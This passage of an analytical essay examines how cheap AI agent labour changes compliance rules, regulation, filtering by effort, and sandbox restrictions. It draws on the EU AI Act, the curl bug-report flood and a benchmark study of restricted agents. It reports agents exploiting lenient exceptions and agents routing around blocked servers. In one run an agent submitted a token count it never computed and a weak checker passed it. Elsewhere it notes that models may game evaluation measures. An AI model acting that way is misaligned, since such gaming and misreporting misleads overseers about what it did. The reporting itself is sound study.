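O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge the obvious danger that dangerous models could arrive before the tool that would trigger the law. This makes the pathogen bill an awkward example for them, because one release could do irreversible harm. They also note that a malicious developer could use the evaluation tool as a training signal, rewarding a model each time the tool rates it as more dangerous.

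They also acknowledge that cost is hard to measure. A government can look up what a tool costs, but it can't easily predict how much each firm will save by using it. Firms know more about their own costs, but they have a reason to exaggerate them if high costs keep the law from taking effect.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota who interviewed O'Keefe and Frazier, asked why the technology industry would build a tool that subjects it to regulation. O'Keefe replied that antitrust law would probably bar companies from agreeing not to build it, and that an outside firm could build it on top of an existing model, if necessary an open one. Frazier thought someone would want the government contract. Rozenshtein also pointed to car emissions, where regulators have often set standards that no existing technology could meet and given manufacturers a few years to meet them.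 Companies bear the loss if they are late under that approach, whereas they lose nothing by delaying under a pure automatability trigger.

Frazier accepted that a trigger favours delay and suggested a backstop that is not in the paper. The law would take effect after, say, 18 months or three years even if no tool existed. This answers much of Rozenshtein's objection, because the companies would face the full cost of compliance if nobody had built the tool. O'Keefe argued that even a trigger without a backstop is a firmer commitment than the usual promise to revisit a problem later, since legislatures do nothing by default. That argument is persuasive only if the alternative is no law at all.

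### How the EU tried a condition and dropped it

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems until compliance tools were available, up to a fixed deadline. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late. According to Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, the Commission would first confirm that standards or other compliance tools were available. The rules would then apply six months later to systems in sensitive areas, such as hiring, and twelve months later to systems built into regulated products. Even without that confirmation, they would apply by 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The proposal set no limit on the tools' price or error rate.

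Business groups disagreed about the condition. SMEunited, which represents small firms, wanted the dates tied to the availability of standards and guidance, according to Niestadt, while CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, preferred fixed dates. Ireland also preferred fixed dates, calling them "essential to provide legal certainty" in member state comments gathered by the Council of the EU in February 2026. Two European Parliament committees gave the same reason for fixed dates in March, according to the Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*.

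The supporters of fixed dates won. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* reports that the negotiators kept the two backstop dates and removed the possibility of an earlier start. The law adopted in June 2026 has the same two dates, according to the Council of the EU's press release on the final vote, *Artificial Intelligence*.

A trigger reduces a firm's uncertainty about what compliance will cost but creates uncertainty about when compliance begins, a practical objection that O'Keefe and Frazier do not discuss at length. A company can budget for a fixed date such as December 2027, but under the sample clause it would have to follow a government department's view of a piece of software and then be ready within a month. A fixed date, however, can arrive before standards and support tools are ready. The European Commission expects the postponement to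 help prevent this, but if the standards and tools are late again, the rules will start without them unless legislators step in.

### The safe harbour and its rewards

If a government can certify a compliance tool, it can also reward firms for using it. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest several versions of such a *safe harbour*. Inspectors might visit users of an approved tool less often. A court might presume that those firms had complied unless the regulator proved otherwise. In the strongest version, proper use of the tool would be conclusive evidence of reasonable care and would rule out negligence suits. O'Keefe and Frazier compare the presumption to the AI Act's codes of practice, which companies can rely on to show that they comply with certain duties.

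Each version gives developers a reason to focus on satisfying the tool's checks. Suppose a developer's own staff find a dangerous ability that the approved tool misses. If the tool's approval creates only a presumption of compliance, a regulator who learns of the finding can still use it against the developer. If the approval is conclusive, the developer gains little legally by testing for anything the tool doesn't check.

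O'Keefe and Frazier would deny protection to firms that give the tool misleading or incomplete information or knowingly manipulate it. They want tools that resist manipulation, and regulators who are confident that the tools make systems safe in use. They also want several competing vendors, to keep prices down. But competition could make gaming worse, because a firm with several approved tools available may choose the most lenient.

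Rozenshtein described the general worry to them as Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. Frazier was not very concerned, because automated compliance as he described it offers no reward for a good result and no relief from other rules. His answer may hold for a simple reporting duty, but the safe harbour in his own paper does offer relief from other rules. O'Keefe agreed more with Rozenshtein, calling Goodhart problems endemic and saying that AI systems might optimise against a measure more aggressively than people do, though he thought AI could also help regulators spot weak measures while drafting.

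### Room for exceptions

A trigger delays when a rule takes effect, but someone still has to write the rule years earlier. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that laws made in alarm at a new technology tend to entrench established companies and replace long-standing legal principles with specialised, brittle rules. Waiting until agents can comply cheaply does not fix a brittle or badly written rule.

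Birgitta Böckeler, who developed the dashboard described in *Maintainability sensors for coding agents*, let her coding agent depart from her rules. She had rebuilt the dashboard from scratch with AI and given the agent almost no written guidance on code quality, because she wanted to see how far automatic feedback alone would take it. Her linter messages therefore had to explain when a rule mattered.

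One rule concerned types, which are labels for the kind of data the code expects. TypeScript, the dashboard's programming language, checks code against these labels. A programmer can switch off the check by writing "any", but this triggers a linter warning. In the warning message, Böckeler explained that types prevent errors, especially for key concepts, but that unnecessary ones clutter the code. Böckeler told the agent to make "a judgment call" and, if it left the type out, to suppress the warning and give a reason.

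For numerical limits, she preferred raising the limit slightly to suppressing the warning. If a function has 54 lines and the limit is 50, the agent might raise the limit to 55. The warning would then return when the function reaches 56 lines, whereas a suppressed warning would not appear even at 500.

The agent mostly used this freedom sparingly. The exception was the limit on complexity (the number of separate paths a program can take through a function), where the agent overused its freedom and had no instruction to treat an increase as a last resort. Böckeler takes this as a sign that the wording of the messages matters. The evidence is suggestive, but complexity may also be harder to reduce than length, and she did not rerun the tasks with the missing message added.

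The episode also shows that exceptions take less effort when an agent makes them. The tedium of suppressing warnings one at a time used to discourage developers from doing it, but an agent can write a plausible reason in a second. If effort no longer limits the number of exceptions, the instructions or a person who reads the exceptions must limit it.

Böckeler worried that all these checks could create "a false sense of security and an illusion of quality". Each new set of rules she switched on flagged real problems along with irrelevant ones, and she feared that an agent given too much feedback would start rebuilding code needlessly. A later review found faults that no limit on length or complexity would catch. For example, three files handling server requests were almost identical, and the code repeated the same request details at every level. She had already noticed that changing how users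 choose a date range meant editing more than 40 files.

### Precise rules and broad standards

Legal scholars have long debated whether to write precise rules or broad standards. A speed limit of 50 km/h is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by when the law gets its content. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a judge decides what a standard requires after they have acted. Rules therefore usually cost more to create, and standards cost more to interpret and apply. People are also more likely to act on a rule, if they can find out cheaply what it requires, than on a standard whose meaning a court will settle later.

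Whether agents' labour savings favour rules or standards depends on which tasks they shorten most, as some invented figures show. Suppose a rule takes 100 hours to write and 0.1 hours to apply to each case, while a standard takes 10 hours to write and one hour to apply. The totals are equal at 100 cases, and above that number the rule takes less time. If agents cut every figure by 90%, the break-even point stays at 100. If they only reduce the writing of the rule to 20 hours, it falls to about 11 cases, which favours rules. If they only reduce the application of the standard to 0.2 hours, it rises to 900, which favours standards.

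Böckeler's project had examples of both. She wanted a rule that code in one layer must not import code from the layer above, and the tool that enforces such rules is hard to configure. AI did nearly all of the configuration. The agent broke the rules a few times and corrected itself after seeing the error.

She also tried having a model judge whether the program's parts depended on each other too much, which is closer to a standard. The model criticised two parts that she had designed that way on purpose when it worked only from counts of imports and calls. A second review, with more expert instructions and access to the code itself, recognised the purpose of both and found the duplicated files. This review was much better but inconsistent, since another run of it found an issue that the first run had missed. Developers can tolerate that inconsistency in a list of suggestions, but in a gate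 it could mean that the same code passes one day and fails the next.

Some lawyers expect computers to strengthen the case for standards, for a related reason. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* argues that the uncertainty of standards, their main drawback, shrinks as software gets better at finding the law and predicting how it will apply. Casey and Niblett (2017), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, go further and expect the choice between rules and standards to disappear. Lawmakers would state a broad goal, and machines would translate it into a vast catalogue of simple commands, called *micro-directives*, one for every situation. A driver might see a speed limit computed for the road, the weather and the time of day. Each command would be easy to follow, but nobody could read the whole catalogue, which is close to what Ohm fears.

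Software and law may well move in different directions. A software team can write a new rule in an afternoon and delete it the next day, so with agents, rules there take very little effort to make. Much of the work of making a statute is getting people to agree on it, and agents don't remove that work. In law, agents may therefore do more for standards than for rules, by making standards easier to apply.

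### Prescribing methods or results

A regulator must also decide whether to prescribe a method, such as a particular filter on a factory chimney, or a result, such as a limit on the chimney's emissions. Rules about results, called *performance standards*, are well regarded because each firm can choose the cheapest way to comply. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) warns that they are not a panacea and urges regulators to look closely at how they would enforce each kind of rule.

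His shorter essay, *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017), describes how performance standards go wrong. Some firms cheat, as Volkswagen did when it evaded American limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years. Others satisfy the letter of a standard in whatever way suits them best. Regulators also often measure one goal and forget another. For example, American regulators once required medicine containers that children could not open. Adults struggled with them too, and many left the containers open, which increased the risk of poisoning. The regulators took years to also require that adults be able to open them.

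Böckeler's length limits failed similarly, producing chains of small components that passed on more and more values. Her limit on the number of arguments would not have caught this, because in React, the library she used, each component receives all its values in one bundle, which counts as a single argument. A limit on the number of values in the bundle would be the equivalent of the second requirement for medicine containers.

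The usual argument for performance standards, that they leave people free to choose the cheapest method, is weaker when an agent can follow any method for almost nothing. That freedom remains valuable where methods differ in materials or side effects, as chimney filters do. Agents may also worsen the pitfalls of performance standards, since an agent can try hundreds of ways of passing a test in the time a person needs for one. This favours prescribing the method where it is easy to check and the result is hard to measure, as with the layers in Böckeler's code and in OpenAI's. But an outdated method is more likely to stay in the rules when agents follow it, because they don't complain as people would.

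In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer study another option, requiring firms to plan for a public goal such as food safety but leaving the details to them. Cheap AI labour probably harms this form of regulation the most. It is valuable because it makes managers think about what could go wrong, and an agent can produce a convincing plan without any manager having done so.

An overseer who doesn't know how strict a rule should be can start by allowing exceptions and counting them. If agents ask for an exception in 40 cases out of 50 and reviewers find most of the reasons sound, the rule is badly written. If they ask only once in 50 and the reason is poor, the overseer can probably make the rule binding. The count is useful only if the instructions discourage needless exceptions.

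## The case against tightening

Most opponents of stricter rules accept that agents make compliance work easier, but they doubt that an overseer should respond by asking for more of it. When the work is easier, everyone can end up demanding more of it, rules that kept careless people out by being tedious can stop working, and people can stop making the complaints that used to expose bad rules.

### Cheaper legal work, same legal bills

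Lawyers have seen the first of these effects before. In *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) distinguish what lawyers produce, such as motions and contracts, from what clients want, such as a settled dispute. AI lowers the cost of each motion. But the outcome of a lawsuit often depends on which side has the better lawyers, so if both sides can file twice as many good motions for the same money, each has to do so to keep up.

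Curl and colleagues' main example is *discovery*, the stage of an American lawsuit in which the two sides must hand over relevant documents. Searchable digital files could have made discovery cheaper, but they also gave lawyers far more to ask for. A party can demand so many documents that its opponent would rather settle, or hand over so many that the useful ones are hard to find. A trade association of defence lawyers estimated that parties produced over a thousand pages for every page used at trial. Large companies reported that their average litigation costs, counting cases with more than $250,000 in legal fees, rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Curl and colleagues admit that the evidence is limited and it is hard to say how much digitisation contributed.

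A neutral court can also increase the work. Federal rules require discovery to be proportional to the needs of the case, and Curl and colleagues think judges may allow more of it as the cost per document falls. Suppose a judge thinks a dispute justifies $100,000 of document review. At $2 per document, that pays for 50,000 documents. If software cuts the price to 20 cents, the judge could allow review of 500,000, and the client would still pay $100,000.

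Courts also have to decide the cases, and Curl and colleagues cite a rough estimate that AI will increase the volume of litigation two- to fivefold. Their example of how courts cope with such an increase is American debt collection lawsuits, which grew from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013. Some state courts responded by leaving cases to assistants or relaxing their standards of evidence.

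The argument is weaker for legal work that nobody opposes, as its authors acknowledge. Effective estate planning, for example, doesn't depend on beating anyone. Contracts fall between contested and unopposed work. American merger agreements grew from 35 to 88 pages between 1996 and 2016, but the legal scholar John Coates considers the extra length a valuable response to new legal risks.

### Rules without an opponent

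On a software team, the developer who asks for a change and the colleague who approves it have the same employer, and neither gains by exhausting the other, so the arms race between opposing counsel doesn't arise. The judge's response still applies, because any overseer who weighs the benefits of a requirement against the work it takes will ask for more when that work decreases.

In the model from the first section, if agents halve the cost of compliance labour from 10 to 5 per unit of strictness, the best strictness rises from 2 to 3.25. This assumes that q stays at 1 and reviewer cost stays at 2.

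| | Labour costs 10, strictness 2 | Labour costs 5, strictness 3.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance labour | 20 | 16.3 |
| Reviewing | 4 | 6.5 |
| Blocked or damaged work | 4 | 10.6 |
| Total cost | 28 | 33.3 |
| Benefit | 36 | 54.4 |
| Net value | 8 | 21.1 |

Although the price of compliance labour halves, spending on it falls by less than a fifth, and the total cost of the rules rises. The overseer is still much better off because the stricter rules catch more faults. The higher cost is therefore no argument against tightening, as long as whoever sets the rules also bears their costs. In a lawsuit, by contrast, each side's extra spending largely cancels out the other's, so nobody gains as the overseer does.

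Many companies don't meet that condition, because they have several overseers. The security, privacy and legal departments may each add rules, counting the faults their own rules catch but not the hours reviewers elsewhere lose. Each department then has a reason to add more rules than is good for the company. Developers used to push back because they had to do the work, and they have less reason to if agents do it.

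Government regulation is more like litigation. A company with something to hide can overwhelm an inspector with well-written documents, as litigants do to each other, and the inspector can respond by demanding more detail. Making paperwork easier to produce may well leave both sides with more to read and no better informed. Ohm raises a separate worry that the law itself will become unreadable.

### Effort as a filter

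Some requirements were useful because they were tedious. In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) explain why a government might put people through a tedious procedure before paying them a benefit. They call such a procedure an *ordeal*, meaning a burden with no value in itself that someone must bear to qualify. In their example, one person would gain 100 units of well-being from a payment and another only 10. If applying reduces well-being by 11 units, only the first person applies, and officials don't have to work out who needs the money more. Eyal and Herlitz count form-filling among the ordeals in health care, along with long waits and travel.

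The same arithmetic applies to reports of software security holes. Suppose a researcher who has found a real hole gains 100 from reporting it, while someone who is only guessing gains 10 from the slim chance of a reward. If a report takes 11 units of effort, the guesser stays away. If an agent cuts the effort to 0.1, both send a report. Doubling the length of the form raises the effort to only 0.2, which deters nobody. To deter the guesser, the form would have to be more than 100 times as demanding, and someone would have to read the completed forms.

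The honest researcher also benefits from losing the ordeal, saving nearly 11 units. But Nichols and Zeckhauser conclude that such restrictions must burden impostors substantially more than the people the programme is meant to help. Paperwork that an agent completes places almost no burden on either group, so it can't meet that condition.

Even among people without agents, a stricter requirement is not necessarily a better filter. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues ran a field experiment on aid payments in Indonesia. When households had to apply in person, the aid reached poorer people than when officials screened everyone automatically. Making applicants travel further reduced the number of applications but didn't improve the selection. If that holds for other requirements, an overseer may get most of the filtering from a modest one and little more from a strict one.

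### Job applications after ChatGPT

The best evidence that AI can break such a filter comes from hiring. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 2.7 million applications for 61,000 small coding jobs on the freelance hiring site Freelancer.com, from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They used a language model to score how closely each application addressed the job.

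Before ChatGPT, an application tailored one standard deviation better than another improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as asking for $26 less, when the average bid was about $149. Employers had good reason to value tailoring because it took effort, and workers who made that effort were more likely to complete the job successfully. After language models spread, employers were willing to pay much less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether a worker would complete the job. The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63.

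To estimate the damage, Galdin and Silbert simulated the earlier market as if written applications carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Employers lost almost nothing, because they also paid lower wages. Most of the loss fell on workers, particularly able ones who could not afford to compete on price.

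Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same website after it gave some paying members an application-writing tool in April 2023. The correlation between tailoring and a *callback*, in which the employer contacts the applicant, fell by 52%. Employers paid more attention to workers' records on the site, and the correlation between callbacks and reputation scores rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion. Employers can hire the same number of people but choose worse ones. However, a large drop in ability would probably have shown up in job completion, so the real harm may have been smaller than the simulated harm.

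Some of the old signal may also have survived. Most people submitted the tool's draft with little or no editing. Workers were more likely to get an offer when they spent longer than usual on editing, though this may be because people take more care over jobs that suit them.

### The reports that swamped curl

Open-source software projects used to benefit from a similar filter. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports on a conference talk by Daniel Stenberg, the creator of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. People once spent a lot of time finding a security flaw in curl before they reported it, and about one report in six was right. With a chatbot, anyone could produce an impressive report with hardly any effort, and the project paid between $500 and $10,000 for a real flaw. One report described an attack through a function that did not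 exist in curl and included faked output from a debugging tool. The share of reports that identified real flaws fell to one in 20 or 30.

Stenberg first tried a stricter form. In a May 2025 post, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, he announced that everyone reporting a flaw would have to declare whether they had used AI. Those who had could expect a stream of follow-up questions. The declaration worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting they had used AI. Stenberg also banned people who sent junk, but they could open a new account the next day. At the end of January 2026, the project stopped paying for reports.

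By spring the junk had disappeared, but not because of the stricter form. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that 15–16% of reports were now real vulnerabilities, about the same share as before AI, and that many of the rest identified ordinary bugs. When someone asked what the project had done, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Ending the payments may also have helped, though his early data in February suggested it made little difference.

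This recovery is a problem for the argument about filters. Reporters may be no more careful than before, because better tools now do much of the checking they used to skip. A project can therefore lose its filter and still receive good submissions, but it will have many more reports to read. In April 2026, curl was receiving reports at about twice the 2025 pace. At the worst confirmation rate, 100 reports contained about four real vulnerabilities and 96 other claims. At the new confirmation rate, 200 reports contain about 31 real vulnerabilities and 169 other claims, and a maintainer has to read them all to find the real ones.

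In July 2026 the project stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. *What the bliss taught us* (2026) describes the maintainers as relieved to finally have time for other work. No emergency came up, although Stenberg could not yet know whether attackers had found anything that month. In October the project began asking people to report less serious vulnerabilities in public, so that outsiders could help assess them.

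### What could replace effort

A fee might deter careless reporters if effort no longer does. Stenberg wrote in 2025 that he would charge people for wasting the project's time if he could. A reader of Brockmeier's article proposed that everyone pay $10 to submit a report and get $20 back if the project accepts it. A reporter would then break even only if the project accepted half of their reports. Curl confirmed about 15.5% of reports in spring 2026. At that rate, the average reporter would lose about $7 per report, so the fee would drive away many of the people who find real flaws. The payment for an accepted report would have to be about $65 for the average reporter to break even. A fee is also harder to afford for a student in a poor country than for a careless professional, and it gives the project a financial reason to reject reports.

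Reputation is harder to fake than effort. Projects that use Vouch, a system built by the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto (Willison, 2026), accept contributions only from people someone has vouched for, and can denounce people who behave badly. But newcomers have no reputation, and Cui and colleagues warn that relying on records may favour established workers over new ones. Galdin and Silbert estimated that the visible characteristics of workers on Freelancer.com, including their records on the site, explained only about 3% of the differences in their ability.

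A project can also ration submissions. Since June 2026, projects on GitHub have been able to limit how many pull requests an outsider has open at once and to exempt contributors they trust, according to GitHub's *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026). A quota restores some of the old filter because each weak submission takes a place that a better one could have had. Someone with three places and thirty ideas has to choose, even if an agent can write up all thirty overnight. But the limit has to be tight. Freelancer.com gives free members six applications a month, while members who pay $8.95 get a hundred and so have little reason to be selective. Projects can also turn off outside pull requests entirely, as GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) describes.

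Quotas and bans both fail if people can open a second account, so a project may have to verify identities. Verification would exclude researchers who have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as those who find a flaw in their own employer's product. Someone would also have to store the identity documents safely.

Most of these problems are smaller inside a company, which knows who its employees are and can hold them responsible for what their agents submit. It may still have to ration exceptions to its rules, since an agent can justify one with almost no effort, as in Böckeler's project. A limit of five exceptions per team each quarter would make each team choose the ones it needs most.

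The overseer can also tighten a different part of the rule by asking for evidence that a machine can check. For a security report, that might be a short program that makes curl crash on a clean computer. An honest reporter's agent can supply this easily, while a report about a function that doesn't exist fails the check before anyone reads it. This is a good reply to the argument about ordeals, but it doesn't cover claims that a program can't test, such as a manager's claim to have thought seriously about a risk.

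### Rules that nobody complains about

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that an organisation learns it is doing badly when its customers or members leave, which he called *exit*, or complain, which he called *voice*. Employees give both kinds of warning about bad rules. They grumble, ask for exemptions and, in the worst case, find another job. Google's engineers relied on such complaints to judge their checks.

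An agent can't leave for another job, and it usually does what a rule requires unless someone tells it to object. In *The peril of laziness lost*, the software engineer Bryan Cantrill (2026) makes a related argument about code: "Work costs nothing to an LLM." He adds, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes at greater length, that people design simple systems partly because they don't want to waste their limited time on clumsy ones. The same reasoning applies to oversight rules, though Cantrill was not writing about them. A developer who has to fill in the same useless field forty times will eventually ask someone to delete it, but an agent will fill it in as readily the four-thousandth time as the first, and the overseer may take the completed fields as a sign that the rule works.

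The evidence that agents defer in this way is indirect. Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* describes an experiment in which researchers used six language models to generate hundreds of conversations between AI agents of higher and lower status. The lower-status agents were easier to persuade and more likely to comply with harmful requests. An agent at work is nearly always a subordinate, but the experiment did not test how agents treat a pointless rule.

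However, a company can record what its agents do. A log can include every blocked attempt, whereas human complaints come mostly from people who are confident or very annoyed. Suppose a naming rule blocks 300 changes in a month, and in 280 of them the agent renames one variable and carries on. The overseer can see that a formatting tool should do the renaming automatically, and can look more closely at the 20 cases in which the agent switched to a longer approach. In *The Accountability Decision*, bbroum similarly recommends treating agents' behaviour as information about how well the organisation's governance works.

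Logs, though, miss more of a rule's effects as agents get better at following rules. An agent that has read the rules will avoid a forbidden approach from the start, so there is no blocked attempt to record. If a rule bans a fast, safe way of storing data, a well-instructed agent may choose a slower way a thousand times without triggering a warning. A programmer in the same position would know that the rule had slowed the work and might mention it to a colleague.

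The company could tell its agents to report rules that seem harmful. But a person's complaint is informative partly because complaining takes effort and may annoy a manager. An agent can write a persuasive objection to any rule in seconds, so the overseer could get many complaints that are as uninformative as the tailored job applications. Rationing may help here too. If each team's agents can nominate only one rule a month, with examples of the work it made worse, there might be few enough nominations for someone to read.

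Someone who knows what each rule is for also has to read the logs. A log can show that an agent rewrote a function to satisfy a rule, but only someone who understands the product can judge whether the first version was better. An overseer could pick twenty blocked or rewritten changes a month and put that question to the people who wanted them. Even without such a review, the overseer should hear complaints about cost, because an agent that spends forty minutes working around a bad rule runs up a bill, and the person who pays it may well object.

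## Is compliance really almost free for an agent?

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how much work compliance takes when a company locks down the computer an agent works on. For example, many companies ban staff from installing software as an administrator. The operating system enforces the ban, so an agent can't ignore it. The agent has to do the compliance labour of finding a permitted way to get the same result.

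Davidovich and colleagues tested twelve models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, such as building a program from source code or setting up a web server. An automatic checker inspects the result. Each model was paired with a *harness*, the program that passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the output. Each pairing attempted every task three times at each of three levels of restriction, for a total of 9,612 runs.

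At the open level, the agent has administrator rights, can reach any website and can write to any folder. The middle level removes the administrator rights. The strict level also limits the agent to 205 listed internet domains and the harness maker's server, and lets it write only to its workspace and a few other folders. Nobody tells the agent about these limits, so it discovers them when a command fails with an ordinary system error.

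All twelve pairings had lower success rates at the strict level than at the open one, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and their costs were 16% to 167% higher. The pairing with the largest rise in cost was not the one with the largest drop in success, as these four examples show.

| Model and harness | Success, open | Success, strict | Cost per task, open | Cost per task, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
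| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | 82.0% | 74.9% | $0.52 | $1.39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 83.9% | 74.2% | $0.51 | $0.66 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex | 71.9% | 53.9% | $0.15 | $0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 73.4% | 55.1% | $1.28 | $1.55 |

Grok 4.5 had both the smallest drop in success and the largest rise in cost. With only three attempts per task, small differences between pairings may be due to chance.

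### A small bill and a large loss

Grok 4.5's cost rose by 167% but is still only $1.39 per task. The most expensive pairing, Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code, cost $4.22 per task at the strict level. An engineer's hour costs far more than either, so Ohm's prediction that compliance will cost almost nothing looks right if we count only spending on the model.

Compliance costs more once failures are counted. Over all 89 tasks, the strict level added $77 to Grok 4.5's bill, which would pay for 46 minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. It also added about six failures. If the engineer needs more than about seven minutes to sort out each one, the failures cost more than the extra model use. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the strict level added only $2 to the bill but 16 failures, so the extra model spending hardly matters by comparison.

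In the model from the first section, compliance labour (c) is therefore small here, but the term for blocked and damaged work is not. A company that tracks only its AI spending could conclude that GPT-5.6 Luna had adapted to the strict level better than any other model, even though its success rate had fallen by 18 points.

### Impossible tasks and faulty checks

Some of these failures were not the agents' fault. To find out how many, Davidovich and colleagues ran each task's official solution at the strict level. It still worked for 50 tasks, and for another 32 they wrote new solutions that stayed within the restrictions. That left seven tasks that nobody could complete.

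In six of the seven, the instructions require the agent to put something in a protected place. Two require it to install a program in a particular system folder, two to install Python packages for the whole system, and two to put settings and logs in folders that the strict level makes read-only. The seventh requires it to count the tokens (the units of text a language model reads) in a dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data that is not among the 205 domains.

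A person given one of these tasks would probably ask for an exception before long, but the agents mostly kept trying. For Grok 4.5, this raised the cost of the seven tasks from about $0.18 per task at the open level to $6.84 at the strict one. These tasks are 8% of the total but account for about 60% of the increase in its bill. The increase was much smaller for some other pairings, such as from $1.38 to $1.88 per task for Claude Sonnet 5. Still, a sudden rise in the cost of one kind of job could partly replace employees' complaints by showing the overseer where to look for a rule that nobody can satisfy.

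Five other tasks had over-specified checks. In one, the agent had to build the database program SQLite and make it available as a command. Without administrator rights, agents did both within their workspace. The checker searched only the administrator's list of program locations, so it failed all 36 attempts. Davidovich and colleagues changed the check to accept the workspace as well, without relaxing any test of whether the program worked, and the success rate rose from 0% to 80.6%, compared with 97.2% at the open level. Most of the original failures therefore came from the checker, and the restrictions did fairly little damage to this task.

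Repairing the check for a statistical sampling program raised the success rate from 0% to 19.4%. Repairing the checks for three other tasks changed nothing. In one of those three tasks, every agent had failed even at the open level. In another, the agents installed a statistics package and nearly always calculated the right averages, but they set up the package so that only their own script could find it. The checker failed them because it could not load the package in a new session. That failure was fair, because the next person to use the computer would have had the same problem.

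The checker for the dataset task made the opposite mistake, passing 13 runs because the agent submitted the correct number of tokens, which was all it checked. In one run that Davidovich and colleagues describe, the network had blocked access to the dataset and the agent had counted nothing. They suggest the model may have memorised the answer, though this can't be proved from the record.

The average success rate across all 89 tasks fell by about 14 points between the open and strict levels over the twelve pairings. It fell by 7.4 points when the seven impossible tasks were removed and the five faulty checks were repaired. Almost half of the 14-point drop therefore came from contradictory instructions and bad checks, which an overseer can fix without loosening any restrictions.

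### Agents run out of time instead of giving up

The runs on the 82 tasks shown to be possible ended as follows. A timeout is a failed run that used at least 95% of the time allowed, and an early stop is a failed run among the shortest tenth for its task.

| Level | Success | Timeout | Wrong solution | Early stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 72.5% | 12.0% | 12.8% | 2.4% |
| Middle (no administrator rights) | 66.9% | 14.5% | 15.5% | 2.6% |
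| Strict | 65.1% | 16.4% | 15.5% | 2.7% |

Timeouts make up about 59% of the added failures and wrong solutions 37%. Agents rarely gave up early. Some of the timed-out runs might have succeeded with a longer limit, but they would have cost more. Wrong solutions are more worrying outside a benchmark, where there may be no checker to catch them.

Three quarters of the loss had already appeared at the middle level, when the agent lost its administrator rights. The network and folder restrictions together took away only another 1.8 points, but they could still do more harm on their own. An ordinary user can't write to most system folders anyway, so a task that breaks when those folders become read-only has often broken already. If Davidovich and colleagues had introduced the restrictions in another order, the network restriction might have accounted for more of the loss.

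To find the source of the added cost, Davidovich and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna to run two tasks 100 times at each of the open and strict levels. When the task was to build CompCert, a compiler for the C programming language, about 84% of runs still succeeded at the strict level, but the median cost nearly tripled. When the task was to train an image classifier with Caffe, an older software library, the median cost also tripled, and success fell from 90% to 29%. After reading all 200 records from the strict level, they attributed 97% of the cost effect to workarounds, such as building a tool from source code when the agent could not install a ready-made version, or looking for substitute data.

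### Finding the damage in advance

The 32 tasks whose official solution no longer worked accounted for 83.5% of the added failures. Success on them fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, and their average cost rose to 2.6 times its open level. On the 50 tasks whose official solution still worked, success went from 73.8% to 71.8%, a change small enough to be noise, and cost rose by 14%. The two groups had been about equally hard at the open level.

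A company can test a new rule without an agent by running old solutions under it. It could take fifty routine jobs for which it has working scripts, run the scripts under the proposed restrictions and see which ones fail. If three fail, somebody can find a permitted route for each and describe it in the agents' instructions. If thirty fail, the company should expect the rule to be expensive, even if the estimated token bill is small. The test can't cover work nobody has done before, and many companies don't have a script for every routine job.

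It would also help to know how much of the loss remains once agents know the restrictions. Davidovich and colleagues deliberately didn't tell the agents about them, so the results show the effect of unannounced rules. An agent that knew from the start that it could install software only in its workspace might avoid several failed attempts.

### What the benchmark leaves out

All of this evidence comes from one benchmark, and its restrictions limit access. None of the tasks involved writing a risk assessment, documenting a change or raising test coverage, the duties Ohm and Sonar have in mind. Those may well be easier for an agent, because a documentation rule doesn't take away a tool it needs for the job.

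The study also has no human comparison. People also lose time when they lose administrator rights, and they could not have completed the seven impossible tasks either. The study shows that strict rules hinder agents, but it can't show whether they hinder agents less than they hinder people.

Davidovich and colleagues also did not measure how much the restrictions improved security. In the statistics task, agents whose requests to the usual package servers failed tried other servers until they found a permitted one that had the package. If the company had blocked the usual servers because it distrusted the package, the restriction slowed the work and achieved nothing. If it wanted all software to come from servers it had vetted, the restriction worked as intended. An overseer needs to know which case applies before deciding whether the restriction is worth a loss of 7.4 points.

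### What a refusal should contain

An overseer can reduce this burden without changing the rule by changing the error message an agent reads when an action fails. In *Permission Denied*, agents did not repeat an attempt after errors that sounded final, such as a message that a folder was read-only. Blocked websites led to far more attempts. Runs that encountered one averaged 10.5 network refusals, although installers that retry automatically caused some of them.

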